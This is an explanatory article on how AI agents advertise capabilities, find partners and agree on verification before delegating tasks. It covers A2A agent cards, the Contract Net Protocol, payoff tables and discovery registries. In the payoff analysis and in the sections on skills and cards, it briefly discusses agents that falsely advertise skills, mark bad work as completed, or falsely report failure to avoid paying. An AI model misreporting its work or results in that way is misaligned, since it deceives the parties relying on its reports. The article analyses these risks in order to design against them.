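# Capability advertisement and verification commitments in task delegation between AI agents

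## What do two agents need to settle before one does work for the other?

An AI agent is a program, today usually one that runs on a large language model, that works toward a goal over many steps. It plans, calls tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Agents also hand parts of their work to other agents. Within one firm this is mostly an engineering matter, because the same people can inspect both agents. Between firms it is more like buying from a stranger. The delegator is the agent that hands over the task, or the person or firm behind that agent. The delegatee is the agent that takes on the task, and the delegator does not control it. A capability advertisement is an agent's machine-readable statement of what it can do and how to reach it, which helps the delegator decide whom to hire. A verification commitment is an agreement,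 made in advance, on what will count as finished. The delegator promises to treat the task as done if evidence of an agreed kind arrives, and the delegatee promises to supply that evidence.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, counts dividing up a job as delegation only when responsibility and authority pass along with the task, so that somebody is accountable for the outcome. An agent can do a job alone, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, pass it to an outside agent it already trusts, or try an outside agent it has never dealt with. The paper also points out that delegation adds overhead, since negotiating, writing terms and checking results all take time and computing. For a small enough job, this overhead outweighs the value of the job.

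The infrastructure for that last option, hiring a stranger, already exists. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol by which agents discover each other and delegate tasks, in April 2025, and the protocol reached a frozen version 1.0 in March 2026. More than 150 organisations support it, according to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026). In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle payments without a person in between, as reported in PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

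### An opaque partner

A delegator that uses A2A gets a description of the other agent, an identifier for the task and the series of states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. According to Ghumare, this constraint explains most of the protocol's design. The constraint is deliberate. The A2A Project listed "opaque execution" among its guiding principles in 2025, and its *Key Concepts in A2A* defines the remote agent as a system whose inner workings the client does not need to know.

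A delegatee can have decent reasons for not showing the delegator how it works. The model may be proprietary, and a firm that sells invoice processing does not want to show its methods to customers, some of them future competitors. Openness would also be of limited help, because the reasoning a language model writes out does not always match what drives its answer. The delegator can therefore judge the delegatee only by what it said beforehand and what it delivers afterwards. The delegatee, in turn, cannot look inside the delegator to learn what the job is really worth, how the delegator will judge the result, or whether it intends to pay.

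In what economists call the principal-agent problem, one party delegates to another that has different motives and knows things the first does not. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect that to matter less once agents act for different owners with objectives nobody else can see. An agent that faithfully serves its owner may still act against the interests of the party delegating to it.

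### One delegation, from description to payment

Suppose a delegator needs an invoice parser, a program that reads suppliers' invoices and returns the supplier, the date and the amount in a fixed format. The parser is worth 180 dollars to the delegator, which offers 100 for it. Doing the work honestly costs the delegatee 60. The delegator holds back 200 invoices that the delegatee has never seen, and running the finished parser over them costs 4 dollars. It also asks for documentation that a person can read. The job then goes roughly like this:

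1. The delegatee describes what it can do, which in A2A means publishing an agent card, a short file with its identity, skills and address.
2. The delegator finds candidates, either by searching such descriptions or by announcing the job and waiting for bids.
3. It chooses one of them, weighing price, speed, privacy and past record.
4. The two agree on terms: the 100 dollars, a deadline, what data the delegatee may see, and an acceptance rule, meaning which evidence will count as completion. For the parser that includes a pass mark on the 200 invoices.
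5. The delegatee does the work, perhaps with progress reports, perhaps passing some of it on.
6. It delivers the parser along with verification evidence, which is whatever it supplies to show that it did the task as agreed. A test log is the obvious candidate here.
7. The delegator, or a verifier acting for it, checks the evidence and accepts or refuses the result.
8. The delegator pays.

Payment may come before the work, or a third party may hold it until the check is over. Tomašev and colleagues put the most emphasis on the agreement. In their scheme, the contract pairs each performance requirement with a way of verifying it and a penalty for breach. Before work starts, the parties also agree on how often the delegatee reports and who may look at its data. Payment, reputation and liability all depend on acceptance, which makes a provisional output final.

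A2A covers the middle of this sequence well but barely covers the end. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's first full version, lists nine values for the state of a task, including submitted, working, completed, failed and rejected. The delegatee notifies the delegator of each change, so "completed" records the delegatee's own view that it has finished, and "rejected" means that the delegatee has declined the job. No state records whether the delegator has accepted or refused the result. A delegator with a complaint cannot raise it inside the finished task, because a message to a task in a final state returns an error, as Ghumare notes. It has to start a new exchange, which may cite the old task by its identifier. Tomašev and colleagues also criticize the protocol for accepting a task marked completed without further verification, and for having no structured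 way to negotiate scope, cost and liability beforehand.

Whatever the two agents agree, each will want to be able to show later who sent what. Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures can help. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one digit on one invoice produces a completely different hash, and with a sound formula nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash as the first. So the delegator can send the hash of its 200 invoices before work begins and keep the invoices themselves secret. If it swaps in harder ones later, the hash won't match. To sign a message, the sender uses two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares. It computes a signature over the message (in practice usually over the message's hash) with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature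 fits both the key and the message. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed that exact message, which makes it hard for the signer to deny it afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues want every participant to sign every message for this reason. But a signature doesn't show which firm stands behind the key, so something else has to establish that. It also doesn't show that the message is true, since a delegatee can sign a test log it made up.

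### The Contract Net Protocol

Much of this sequence is more than forty years old. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described how processors on a network could share out work through something close to competitive bidding. A node with a task to hand out is the task's manager, and a node that carries it out is a contractor. These roles are not fixed, so a contractor may split its task and become the manager of the pieces it awards to others.

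Smith's worked example is a network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Node 25 has computing power but no sensors, so it broadcasts a task announcement with four parts. A task abstraction briefly describes the task and gives the manager's location. An eligibility specification restricts bidding to nodes that have sensors and are in the manager's area. A bid specification asks for each bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors. The last part is a deadline for bids. Sensor nodes rank the announcements they receive by distance, and each bids to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. Node 42 bids with three sensors, two of one type and one of another, and node 25 sends back an award naming the two it should use. The contractor then sends interim reports if the manager needs partial results, and a final report when the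 task is complete.

Smith valued mutual selection, in which each side evaluates the other's information by its own criteria, with no central controller. For example, the manager picks sensor nodes that are well spread out, and the nodes pick a manager close by. Today's agent marketplaces are designed to do much the same thing.

But Smith designed the protocol for what he called "cooperative task execution" by nodes on the same side, which need one another because none has enough information to solve the whole problem. The protocol assumes this cooperation throughout. A manager takes a bidder's description of its sensors as true, and the protocol has no step for testing it. Smith made bids binding because letting winners refuse would add at least one message per transaction, so a bidder that wins several contracts at once must queue the work. The manager can terminate a contract with a single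 message, and the protocol has no way to compensate the contractor or set a price.

When the contractor's final report arrives, the manager runs what Smith calls a "report acceptance procedure", which only determines what to do with the contents. By default, it files them with the contract. The manager doesn't send a message telling the contractor whether it has accepted the result. The protocol's "acceptance" and "refusal" messages are sent by a contractor, to take or turn down a contract that a manager has offered it without bidding. Similarly, a worker uses A2A's "rejected" state to turn down a task.

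These gaps were not defects in 1980, because sensor nodes are not paid and one user supplies the procedures for both sides in Smith's simulator. They become a problem when the nodes have different owners. A self-interested contractor could then bid on everything and complete only the jobs that pay best, and a self-interested manager could take the report without replying.

The tender format has come back with language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adapts it by sending the announcement to a list of agents known from their cards, and its sample code allows ten seconds for bids. Bidders state their expected completion time, their confidence and the resources they need. The announcement includes evaluation criteria, but the sequence still ends where Smith's did, with the contractor reporting back. Most criticism of the format concerns the contractor's side. *Agent Capability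 Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) criticizes the original for describing abilities statically and for lacking security mechanisms to verify those descriptions. Smith's nodes either had a sensor or did not, but *COALESCE* (2025), which studies outsourcing among language-model agents, points out that an agent's skills are often a matter of quality, and that it may perform the same task well one time and badly the next. This makes it hard to judge a bid, and equally hard to say whether the contractor has kept its contract.

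### Two doubts, and what they cost

When the two agents have separate interests, the delegator needs to know whether the delegatee can and will do the work, and the delegatee needs to know whether the delegator will accept and pay for good work once it is delivered. We can quantify both risks with the invoice parser example. We assume that a parser that fails is worth nothing, that a delegatee that does no real work spends nothing, that the delegator pays for the test, and that the delegator can keep using any files it has received.

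| What happens | Delegator | Delegatee |
|---|---|---|
| Good parser, tested and paid for | 180 − 100 − 4 = 76 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| Good parser, tested, kept and not paid for | 180 − 4 = 176 | −60 |
| Worthless parser, paid for without a test | −100 | 100 |
| Worthless parser, tested and refused | −4 | 0 |

A cheap test can make it worthwhile for a delegator to try an agent it doesn't know. If the delegator pays in advance without testing, it comes out ahead on average only when the chance of a good parser is above 100/180, or about 56 percent. If it tests before paying, and the test never errs, a bad parser costs it 4 dollars instead of 100, so the deal is worth trying whenever that chance is above 4/80, or 5 percent.

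A test by itself does nothing for the delegatee. The delegatee spends 60 dollars before it is paid, so it needs a better than 60 percent chance that good work will earn the 100. A test doesn't change that figure if the delegator both runs it and decides what to do about the result. As the table shows, the delegator is 100 dollars better off refusing to pay for a good parser than paying for it. A delegatee that expects this will decline the job or ask for its money up front, which brings back the 56 percent. Both would then lose a trade that would leave the delegator 76 dollars better off and the delegatee 40.

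Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to protect the delegatee as rigorously as the delegator, with compensation if the delegator cancels. Their list of threats includes delegators that report false failures to ruin a competitor's reputation. But even without spite, a delegator has a motive to report a false failure if it stands to gain 100 dollars.

The documentation is harder to verify than the parser. Two parties can rerun the parser over 200 invoices and get the same score, but they can read the same manual and honestly disagree about whether it is clear. Tomašev and colleagues advise splitting a task until someone can check each piece precisely. Separating the code from the documentation is easy and lets the code be tested on its own, but the quality of the documentation is still a matter of judgment. A delegator that wants to keep its 100 dollars can claim that the manual is unreadable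 without disputing the parser's score, unless it has committed beforehand to a way of settling that question.

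## How do agents describe what they can do?

Before a delegator can offer an agent 100 dollars to build an invoice parser, it has to find out which agents claim they can build one. An A2A agent makes that claim in its agent card, a JSON file of named fields and their values stored as plain text. The agent's operator publishes the card at a fixed path on its own web server, so any client that knows the server's name can fetch it. For version 1.0 of the protocol, the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines 14 fields for a card, eight of them required.

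The delegatee in the invoice example might publish this card, with a real web address in place of the words in brackets:

```json
{
  "name": "Parser Builder",
  "description": "Writes programs that extract data from business documents.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "(web address of the agent)",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
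    }
  ],
  "capabilities": {
    "streaming": false,
    "pushNotifications": true,
    "extendedAgentCard": true
  },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "token": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/zip", "text/markdown"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "build-invoice-parser",
      "name": "Build an invoice parser",
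      "description": "Writes and documents a parser that returns the supplier, date and amount from each invoice in a fixed format. Highly accurate on all common layouts.",
      "tags": ["invoices", "parsing", "data extraction"],
      "examples": ["Write a parser for invoices like these samples."]
    }
  ]
}
```

### The fields of the card

This card has all eight required fields and one optional field, `securitySchemes`. The name and description apply to the agent as a whole. The version is the operator's release number, not the version of A2A. The field's definition doesn't specify when to change that number, so an operator could switch the agent to a different language model and leave the version at 2.1.0.

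The `supportedInterfaces` field lists the ways to reach the agent, with the preferred one first. Each entry has a web address, a protocol binding and a version of A2A. A binding is a way of packaging A2A messages for transmission. The three standard bindings are JSON-RPC, gRPC and HTTP with JSON, and an agent that offers several must provide the same functions through each. An entry can also include a `tenant` value, which directs messages to the right agent when several share one address. Cards for the previous version, 0.3, had one main address and one protocol version at the top level. Version 1.0 moved both into the list of interfaces, which has caused confusion in at least one survey of published cards.

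The input and output modes are media types, the standard labels for file formats. This agent takes plain text and PDF files and returns a ZIP archive of code along with documentation in Markdown. A skill can override these defaults with its own.

The remaining optional fields are mostly administrative. `provider` gives the organisation and its website, `documentationUrl` links to a manual and `iconUrl` to a picture. `securitySchemes` lists the ways a client can log in, such as an API key or OAuth 2.0, and `securityRequirements` specifies which a client needs. The client has to obtain the credentials outside the protocol. The last field, `signatures`, holds digital signatures over the card, which help a client check who issued it.

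An operator may not want to show everything to the public. If the public card sets `extendedAgentCard` to true, a client can log in and request a second, fuller card. The agent may vary this card's contents with the client's level of access, for example by showing some skills only to regular customers. The client should then use the extended card instead of the public one until the client's session ends or the card's version changes. Both cards have the same structure, so the extended card can list more skills but can't add new kinds of field.

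### Capabilities and skills

On an agent card, capabilities are different from skills, although the words mean the same thing in ordinary English. The `capabilities` field covers optional features of the protocol: whether the agent can stream live updates, whether it can send notifications to an address the client supplies, whether it has an extended card, and which extensions (additions to A2A) it supports.

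The A2A specification defines an error for each of these entries. The parser builder's card has streaming set to false, so if the delegator tries to open a stream, the agent must return an `UnsupportedOperationError`. An agent that doesn't declare push notifications must return a `PushNotificationNotSupportedError` if a client tries to set one up. The agent must also return an error if its card marks an extension as required and the client doesn't declare support for it. A delegator can therefore test these entries in a few seconds, before it sends any invoices, and an agent that falsely advertises streaming will fail the first time the delegator tries to use it.

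No such test exists for skills. A skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and at least one tag, and it may have example requests, but everything except the identifier is free text for a person or a language model to read. The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and describes them as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at", without defining how likely. It defines an error for a file type that a skill doesn't support, so the delegator can find out whether the agent takes PDFs, but it has no error for a skill the agent lacks. In that case, the agent will either report that the task failed or deliver bad work and mark the task completed.

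An A2A message has fields for its content, task and context, but none for naming a skill, so a client has no standard way to request a skill by its identifier. Instead, the client describes the job in the message and the agent works out what to do with it. The two sides could agree to put the identifier in the message's free-form metadata, but the core protocol doesn't specify this.

An agent could publish the card above word for word whether its parsers always work or never work. The delegator in the example should pay in advance only if the chance of success is above 56 percent, and "highly accurate on all common layouts" does little to establish that. The delegatee also bears no cost if the phrase is false, because the card doesn't oblige it to refund anything.

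Software that works with cards can make the imbalance worse. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed card for remote agents, with only the name, description, interfaces, version and skills. This card keeps the prose about abilities but omits the capabilities, the part a client could have tested.

### Schemas and taxonomies

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, describes abilities more precisely. An MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, usually a prose description, and an input schema, which formally defines the tool's arguments. Since a June 2025 revision, a tool can also have an output schema. For a tool that reads invoices, the schemas might specify one PDF as input and, as output, a supplier as text, a date, and an amount as a number. A program can check each result against the output schema and reject any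 result without an amount.

A schema fixes only the shape of an answer, so it can't detect that an amount of 1,450 should have been 1,540. Checking that requires something like the delegator's 200 held-back invoices. The model still chooses between tools largely by reading their descriptions, as it would with A2A skills. MCP also lets a server attach hints to a tool, such as that it only reads data, but the MCP specification requires clients to treat those hints as untrusted unless they trust the server.

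A2A's designers had some reason not to copy MCP's tool schemas. An MCP client calls a tool by name with arguments that fit a schema, and usually gets one result back. An A2A client hands over a job, such as writing a parser and its manual, and the agent may come back with questions halfway through. A useful schema for such work is hard to write.

The Open Agent Schema Framework (OASF) is meant to standardize the labels instead. It comes from AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started and that now belongs to the Linux Foundation. An OASF record identifies each skill by its numbered place in a shared tree. For example, text completion is a branch of natural language generation, which is a branch of natural language processing. If one firm sells "invoice parsing" and another sells "bill reading", both can use the same label, and a search for it finds both.

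OASF's labels are only as specific as the categories in its tree, though, so an agent that handles clean printed invoices may well get the same label as one that can also read creased, handwritten ones. The labels also don't indicate quality, so a poor parser can carry the same label as a good one. OASF makes agents easier to sort, and operators can use it alongside A2A because an OASF record can include an agent's A2A card.

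### Older descriptions in formal logic

Researchers wanted much more than this twenty years ago. Sycara, Widoff, Klusch and Lu (2002) designed LARKS, the Language for Advertisement and Request for Knowledge Sharing, so that software agents could advertise and request services in the same format. A LARKS description has slots for the context of the service, the types of data involved, the inputs and outputs, and logical constraints on each. For invoice reading, the input would be a document of type "invoice". Constraints might require the input to be printed and in English, and the output amount to equal the total due on the invoice.

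OWL-S, which Martin and colleagues submitted to the World Wide Web Consortium in 2004, did something similar for web services. It built on OWL, a language for writing ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of kinds of things and the relations between them. An OWL-S profile describes a service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. Outputs are information the service returns, while effects are changes in the world. In the submission's bookselling example, the input is a credit card number, and a precondition is that the card exists and is not overdrawn. The output is a receipt, and the effect is that the buyer owns the book, which then travels from the seller's warehouse to the buyer's address.

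Descriptions like these let a program work out whether a service fits a request. If the ontology defines every invoice as a business document, the program can prove that a service that accepts any business document also accepts invoices. A language model reading the parser builder's card would probably reach the same conclusion, but this isn't guaranteed, and a different model might interpret "common layouts" differently.

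The move to prose also lost two slots that matter for delegation: preconditions and constraints on the output. An honest provider could use preconditions to state its limits. An output constraint is close to an acceptance rule, since somebody can test the result against it. If the card's description included the sentence "the amount equals the total due on the invoice", a delegator could hold the agent to it, whereas "highly accurate" is too vague to enforce.

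But the formal languages took a lot of work to use. Someone had to write each description in logic, and two firms that had never met had to share an ontology or find someone to translate between theirs. Few companies did this work. With prose descriptions, a model can connect "accounts payable document extraction" to invoice parsing without an agreed vocabulary. Kin Lane, who writes the site API Evangelist, estimates that publishing a valid agent card takes about twenty minutes.

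A provider could declare a false effect in OWL-S as easily as it can write a false sentence on an agent card. The older formal languages allowed more precise claims, so false ones were easier to expose, but neither those languages nor agent cards establish whether a claim should be believed.

### What a card has no field for

An A2A card has no standard field for some of what the delegator wants to know: the agent's measured success rate, its limits (such as the largest job it will take), its price, the evidence it is willing to supply, and the tests it is willing to face. Google Cloud's reference for version 1.0 lists the same 14 fields as the specification.

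In their February 2026 framework for delegation, Tomašev and colleagues wrongly describe the agent card as listing pricing and verifiers as well as an agent's capabilities. Version 1.0 of the format, released a month after the paper, has no field for either, and neither does the earlier 0.3-style card in Google Cloud's documentation. An operator could add both through an extension, and the paper's own scheme would need something similar, but an ordinary client can't expect to find them.

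Operators who sell services put commercial terms in the description instead. APIs.io, a public catalog of APIs (interfaces through which one program uses another), collects agent cards, and the largest ones it lists in *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* contain many such terms. Coin Railz advertises 80 pay-per-call services, and an agent called Sandbox Contractor gives prices starting at a tenth of a cent. Macaroon Network is a marketplace with 79 skills on its card. According to its description, every listing has a "falsifiable acceptance predicate", meaning a condition that a result can fail, and payment goes through only when the result passes.

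That is nearly the arrangement our invoice delegator is looking for, but it is written as a sentence, so a program that compares cards can't rely on finding the predicate in a known place or tell whether another marketplace offers the same protection in different words. Accuracy figures have the same problem. If the parser builder wrote "97 percent accurate" in its description, the delegator would still not know which invoices were tested, when, or who measured the accuracy.

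### What published cards contain

The best public data on agent cards comes from APIs.io and from Lane, who helped build its collection of cards, so the two sources are not independent. For a first survey in July 2026, described in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (2026), Lane requested a card from each of the 22,341 host names in the APIs.io catalog, trying both the current path and the one A2A used before version 0.3. 20,185 hosts answered, and 65 providers served a card. Fifteen of the 65 still used the old path, where a current client won't look.

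Lane graded ten of the 65 cards as conformant and 14 as nearly so, and failed the other 41, including cards from well-known companies such as Cloudflare. Lane mostly blamed the lack of tools that companies could use to find errors in their cards. That seems fair, since even a sample card in the A2A specification leaves out the required version field.

Some of the failures came from the survey's own checklist. It marked cards down for using `supportedInterfaces`, the version 1.0 name, instead of `additionalInterfaces`, the version 0.3 name. It also marked eight cards as lacking a top-level address, which version 1.0 no longer has. The documentation for *a2a-protocol-types 0.3.3*, a software library for A2A, describes these changes. Other failures were real in either version, such as the 12 cards whose skills were not in a list, but the checklist's errors weaken the title's claim about "most"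 cards.

APIs.io has since corrected some of this. In September, it reported that 52 of its 226 grades had been wrong, 46 of them too harsh (*One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry*, 2026). A program now grades every card by checking that its capabilities form an object (a set of named values), that its skills form a list, and that it has a `protocolVersion`. On 16 September, 160 of the 226 cards passed.

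By 21 September the catalog had grown to 421 providers, of which 258 (61 percent) were conformant. The number of agents is unlikely to have nearly doubled in five days, so most of the increase probably came from a wider search. The providers listed 2,667 skills in total, an average of about six each, but a few cards are far longer. The ten longest conformant cards list 625 skills, nearly a quarter of the total, and the longest, from a seller of European company data, Sirenic, lists 116.

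A card labeled "conformant" may not meet version 1.0, because the three checks cover only two of the eight fields that version requires. The third check is for `protocolVersion`, which version 1.0 places in each interface (*What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*). If the program looks for it only at the top level, it will fail cards that follow the new specification exactly. The catalog lists ten of the 14 longest conformant cards under version 0.3. *The A2A CLI turns any script into an agent* (2026) reports that a command-line tool for A2A refused APIs.io's own card in October.

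A valid card doesn't always lead to an A2A agent, either. Several of the ten cards that passed in July pointed to MCP servers, including one from the software company Pydantic and one from Phish.in, a concert recording archive whose card lists 16 skills. According to Lane, companies want a standard file for describing what they offer to agents, and they use the agent card because it is the best known, whether or not they intend to use A2A.

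Counting public cards also misses much of A2A's actual use. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* counted more than twice as many supporting organisations as Lane found providers with cards. Some of those organisations surely support the protocol in name only, but others may use it only internally. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, used A2A to connect an assistant they had built to three specialist agents, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026). Agents like these don't need to advertise to outsiders, so a survey of public websites would not count them.

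By November the number of conformant cards had reached 934, according to Lane's *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card* (2026). Lane then began comparing companies by hand, checking one that had a card against two of its competitors. Most had what Lane calls a docs-platform card. The company's documentation host serves this card, which lists one generic skill (*OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, 2026). The social network X and the coding platforms Replit and Lovable have docs-platform cards. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, was an exception. Lane chose the companies rather than sampling them, so docs-platform cards may not be a majority of all 934. The comparisons do suggest that documentation hosts account for some of the growth since September.

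In July, Lane called the agent card one of the few signals of agent readiness that nobody can fake, since a card exists only if the provider puts it on its own server. Cards from a documentation host weaken that argument, because a company can now have a valid card, with the one skill the specification requires, without anyone there having decided to take on work from other agents.

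## How do agents find partners and choose among them?

An agent card is useful only to a client that already knows which server to ask. The delegator in the invoice example needs a parser but doesn't know about Parser Builder, so it must first find agents that might do the job and then choose one.

### Addresses, registries and names

The simplest way to find a card is to look for it at its fixed address, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Web standards reserve the `.well-known` folder on every web server for files that programs expect to find there. Other projects use the folder too, and Lane's *What Your Agentic Front Door Should Look Like In .well-known* (2026) tracks 119 such paths, 63 of them permanent. None of these paths helps a delegator find a firm whose name it doesn't know.

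An agent can find partners through a registry, a service that stores or indexes capability advertisements and answers searches over them. In a curated registry, the operator decides which agents to list. A company might run one for its staff, with a dozen approved suppliers. A2A allows for registries but doesn't define a standard interface for them, as Rijo notes in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), so a client written for one registry may not work with another.

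In the early 2000s, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, specified a registry for software agents called the Directory Facilitator. Agents registered their services, other agents searched the entries, and one directory could pass a search on to another. FIPA warned that the directory could not guarantee the accuracy of its entries, and that an agent could still refuse to perform a service it had advertised.

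Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI) was a similar standard for web services. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran public UDDI registries that copied entries from one another, and closed them in January 2006. The companies said the project had met its goals by showing that the technology worked with more than 50,000 entries. Critics said the registries had filled up with test entries and dead links. Anyone could register a service, and nobody had to keep the entry current. UDDI lasted longer inside companies, where somebody was responsible for the registry.

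Some newer projects build on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses. The Agent Name Service gives each agent a name that contains its version and domain, such as `ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com`. It backs the name with certificates and a transparency log, a public record that makes later tampering visible. Its specifications are still drafts, according to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation details intent to launch Agent Name Service* reports that the Linux Foundation has said it intends to launch the service. A system like this lets the delegator confirm that it has reached the agent it meant to reach, but the delegator still has to search to learn which agents build invoice parsers.

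An agent can also announce the job and wait for bids, as in the Contract Net Protocol. No broadcast channel reaches every agent on the internet, so the delegating agent needs either a list of likely bidders or a marketplace where agents look for work.

### Agentic Resource Discovery

The Agentic Resource Discovery specification (ARD) combines fixed addresses with searchable registries. It covers A2A agents, MCP tools and other services that a model can call. A coalition that included Google, Microsoft and GitHub published it as an open draft in June 2026, according to Southern's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* (2026). Version 0.91 (Bu, Guha and Smith, *ARD Specification*, 2026) is dated 26 August and is still a proposal.

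A publisher describes its agents in a catalog file on its own domain, normally at `/.well-known/ai-catalog.json`. It can also point to the file from its web pages or its DNS records. Registries then crawl these files much as search engines crawl websites. Parser Builder's entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "identifier": "urn:air:parserbuilder.example:documents:invoice-parser",
  "displayName": "Parser Builder",
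  "type": "application/a2a-agent-card+json",
  "url": "(web address of the agent card)",
  "description": "Writes and documents invoice parsers.",
  "tags": ["invoices", "parsing"],
  "representativeQueries": [
    "write a program that reads supplier invoices",
    "build a parser for PDF invoices"
  ]
}
```

The layout follows the May draft of the *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) but uses the newer `urn:air` prefix that API Evangelist documents. An entry must have an identifier, a name and a type, and must either link to the agent's full description or include it. It can also include two to five sample queries, which registries use to match the entry to requests.

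Version 0.91 adds a way for entries to borrow terms from outside vocabularies. A publisher could use this to list a price or a maximum job size, which A2A cards have no fields for. Bu, Guha and Smith don't specify which vocabularies registries will recognize, so people may be able to search by those terms in some registries but not others.

The identifier includes the publisher's domain, which is meant to stop a stranger from listing a tax agent as Google's. Under the May draft, a registry or client compares that domain with the identity in the entry's trust manifest, a block of identity and compliance information. If the agent can't prove cryptographically that it belongs to the domain, the registry or client rejects it. But the trust manifest is optional. In the draft's example for solo developers, a catalog on GitHub Pages lists an agent under Hugging Face's domain and has no manifest,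 so a registry would need some other way to confirm the link. Even a complete check establishes only who published the entry, not whether the publisher is competent.

To search, the delegator sends a registry a query like this:

```json
{
  "query": {
    "text": "write and document a parser for supplier invoices",
    "filter": {
      "type": ["application/a2a-agent-card+json"],
      "tags": ["invoices", "accounting"]
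    }
  },
  "federation": "referrals",
  "pageSize": 5
}
```

The registry matches the text by relevance and applies the filters strictly. This query returns only A2A agents tagged with "invoices" or "accounting". Each result has a relevance score from 0 to 100. Bu and colleagues forbid clients to treat this score as a rating of trust or safety, so a 95 for Parser Builder would mean only that its entry fits the request.

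The `federation` setting determines whether and how a search extends beyond the first registry. With `none`, the registry searches only its own index. With `auto`, it also queries other registries and merges their results with its own. With `referrals`, it returns its own results plus the addresses of other registries, and the delegator decides which of them to query. For example, a firm's internal registry might return one approved supplier and refer the delegator to two public registries. Referrals take more requests, but they let the delegator control who learns about the job. Registries may also compute scores differently, so in merged results a 95 from one isn't necessarily better than an 88 from another.

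Once the delegator has picked an entry, it fetches the agent card and contacts the agent through A2A. ARD is not involved after that.

### Directories without a central index

AGNTCY, the project behind the OASF skill labels, runs a directory that no single operator holds. AGNTCY (2026) presents it as a low-level protocol on which others can build registries. The participating servers share a distributed hash table, a lookup table spread over many machines, any of which can find where a given key is stored. A search first maps a skill label to the identifiers of matching records, then maps an identifier to the servers that hold the record. Each identifier is a hash of the record, so a client can tell if anyone has altered the text. An ARD publisher, by contrast, can rewrite the description at the same address at any time.

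A table of this kind finds only exact keys, so it cannot directly match a request in ordinary language to a suitable agent, as Wang, You and colleagues point out in *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2026). AGNTCY's directory therefore depends on publishers choosing the right labels. AGNTCY places the directory underneath ARD so that a registry could search by meaning through ARD's interface and use the directory for storage and routing.

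NANDA, a project from MIT, keeps its shared index of agents as small as possible. The index holds a short signed record for each agent, which points to a separate document with the agent's abilities and credentials. The agent's operator can update that document without changing the index.

Neither design stops providers from abandoning their entries, as many did with UDDI. Wang, You and colleagues propose signed descriptions that expire after a short time unless the agent keeps renewing them, so an abandoned entry would disappear by itself. Their proposal is meant for personal agents on phones and laptops, which may be reachable but unable to take work because the battery is low or the owner has changed a permission.

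### Adoption

A2A had more than 50 partners at its launch, according to Rijo, and more than 150 supporting organizations by 27 August 2026, when it joined the Agentic AI Foundation. By then Google Cloud, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry had built in support for it. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) also lists ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP as users. None of this shows how many agents accept work from strangers or how many jobs those agents finish. In November the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was close to release.

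ARD is much newer. GitHub's Agent Finder and Hugging Face's Discover already implement it, according to the project's introduction, *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* promised support in its Agent Platform "in the coming months". In September, Google's website-testing tool Lighthouse added a check for ARD, as Southern reported in *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* (2026). The check will probably lead more site owners to publish catalogs, though some may do so only to pass it, just as some companies have an agent card only because their documentation host made one.

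### From a query to a shortlist

A registry can match a request to its entries in several ways. One is keyword search, which finds entries that share words with the request. It takes little compute and is predictable, but a search for "invoice parser" misses an agent listed as a "bill reader" and may return one that only sends invoices.

Embedding search compares meanings. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

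similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the directions are nearly the same. "Bill reader" and "invoice parser" would score high. "Reads handwritten invoices" and "cannot read handwritten invoices" might also score high, because both are about the same thing.

A language model can read the descriptions themselves, notice the "cannot", and weigh several requirements together. But reading thousands of entries is slow and expensive, and they may not fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time. ARD therefore leaves the first search to a registry, and a model can then choose from a short list.

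Wang, You and colleagues describe a procedure for getting to that list. First, the search removes every agent that fails a hard requirement, such as a valid signature or an acceptable privacy policy. It then scores the rest:

score = w₁ × relevance + w₂ × service quality + w₃ × trust hints − w₄ × cost

The delegator sets the weights w₁ to w₄, and the highest-scoring agents make the shortlist. Because the filter comes first, a low price can't make up for an unmet requirement. Much of the input still comes from the advertisers, including their estimates of speed and cost.

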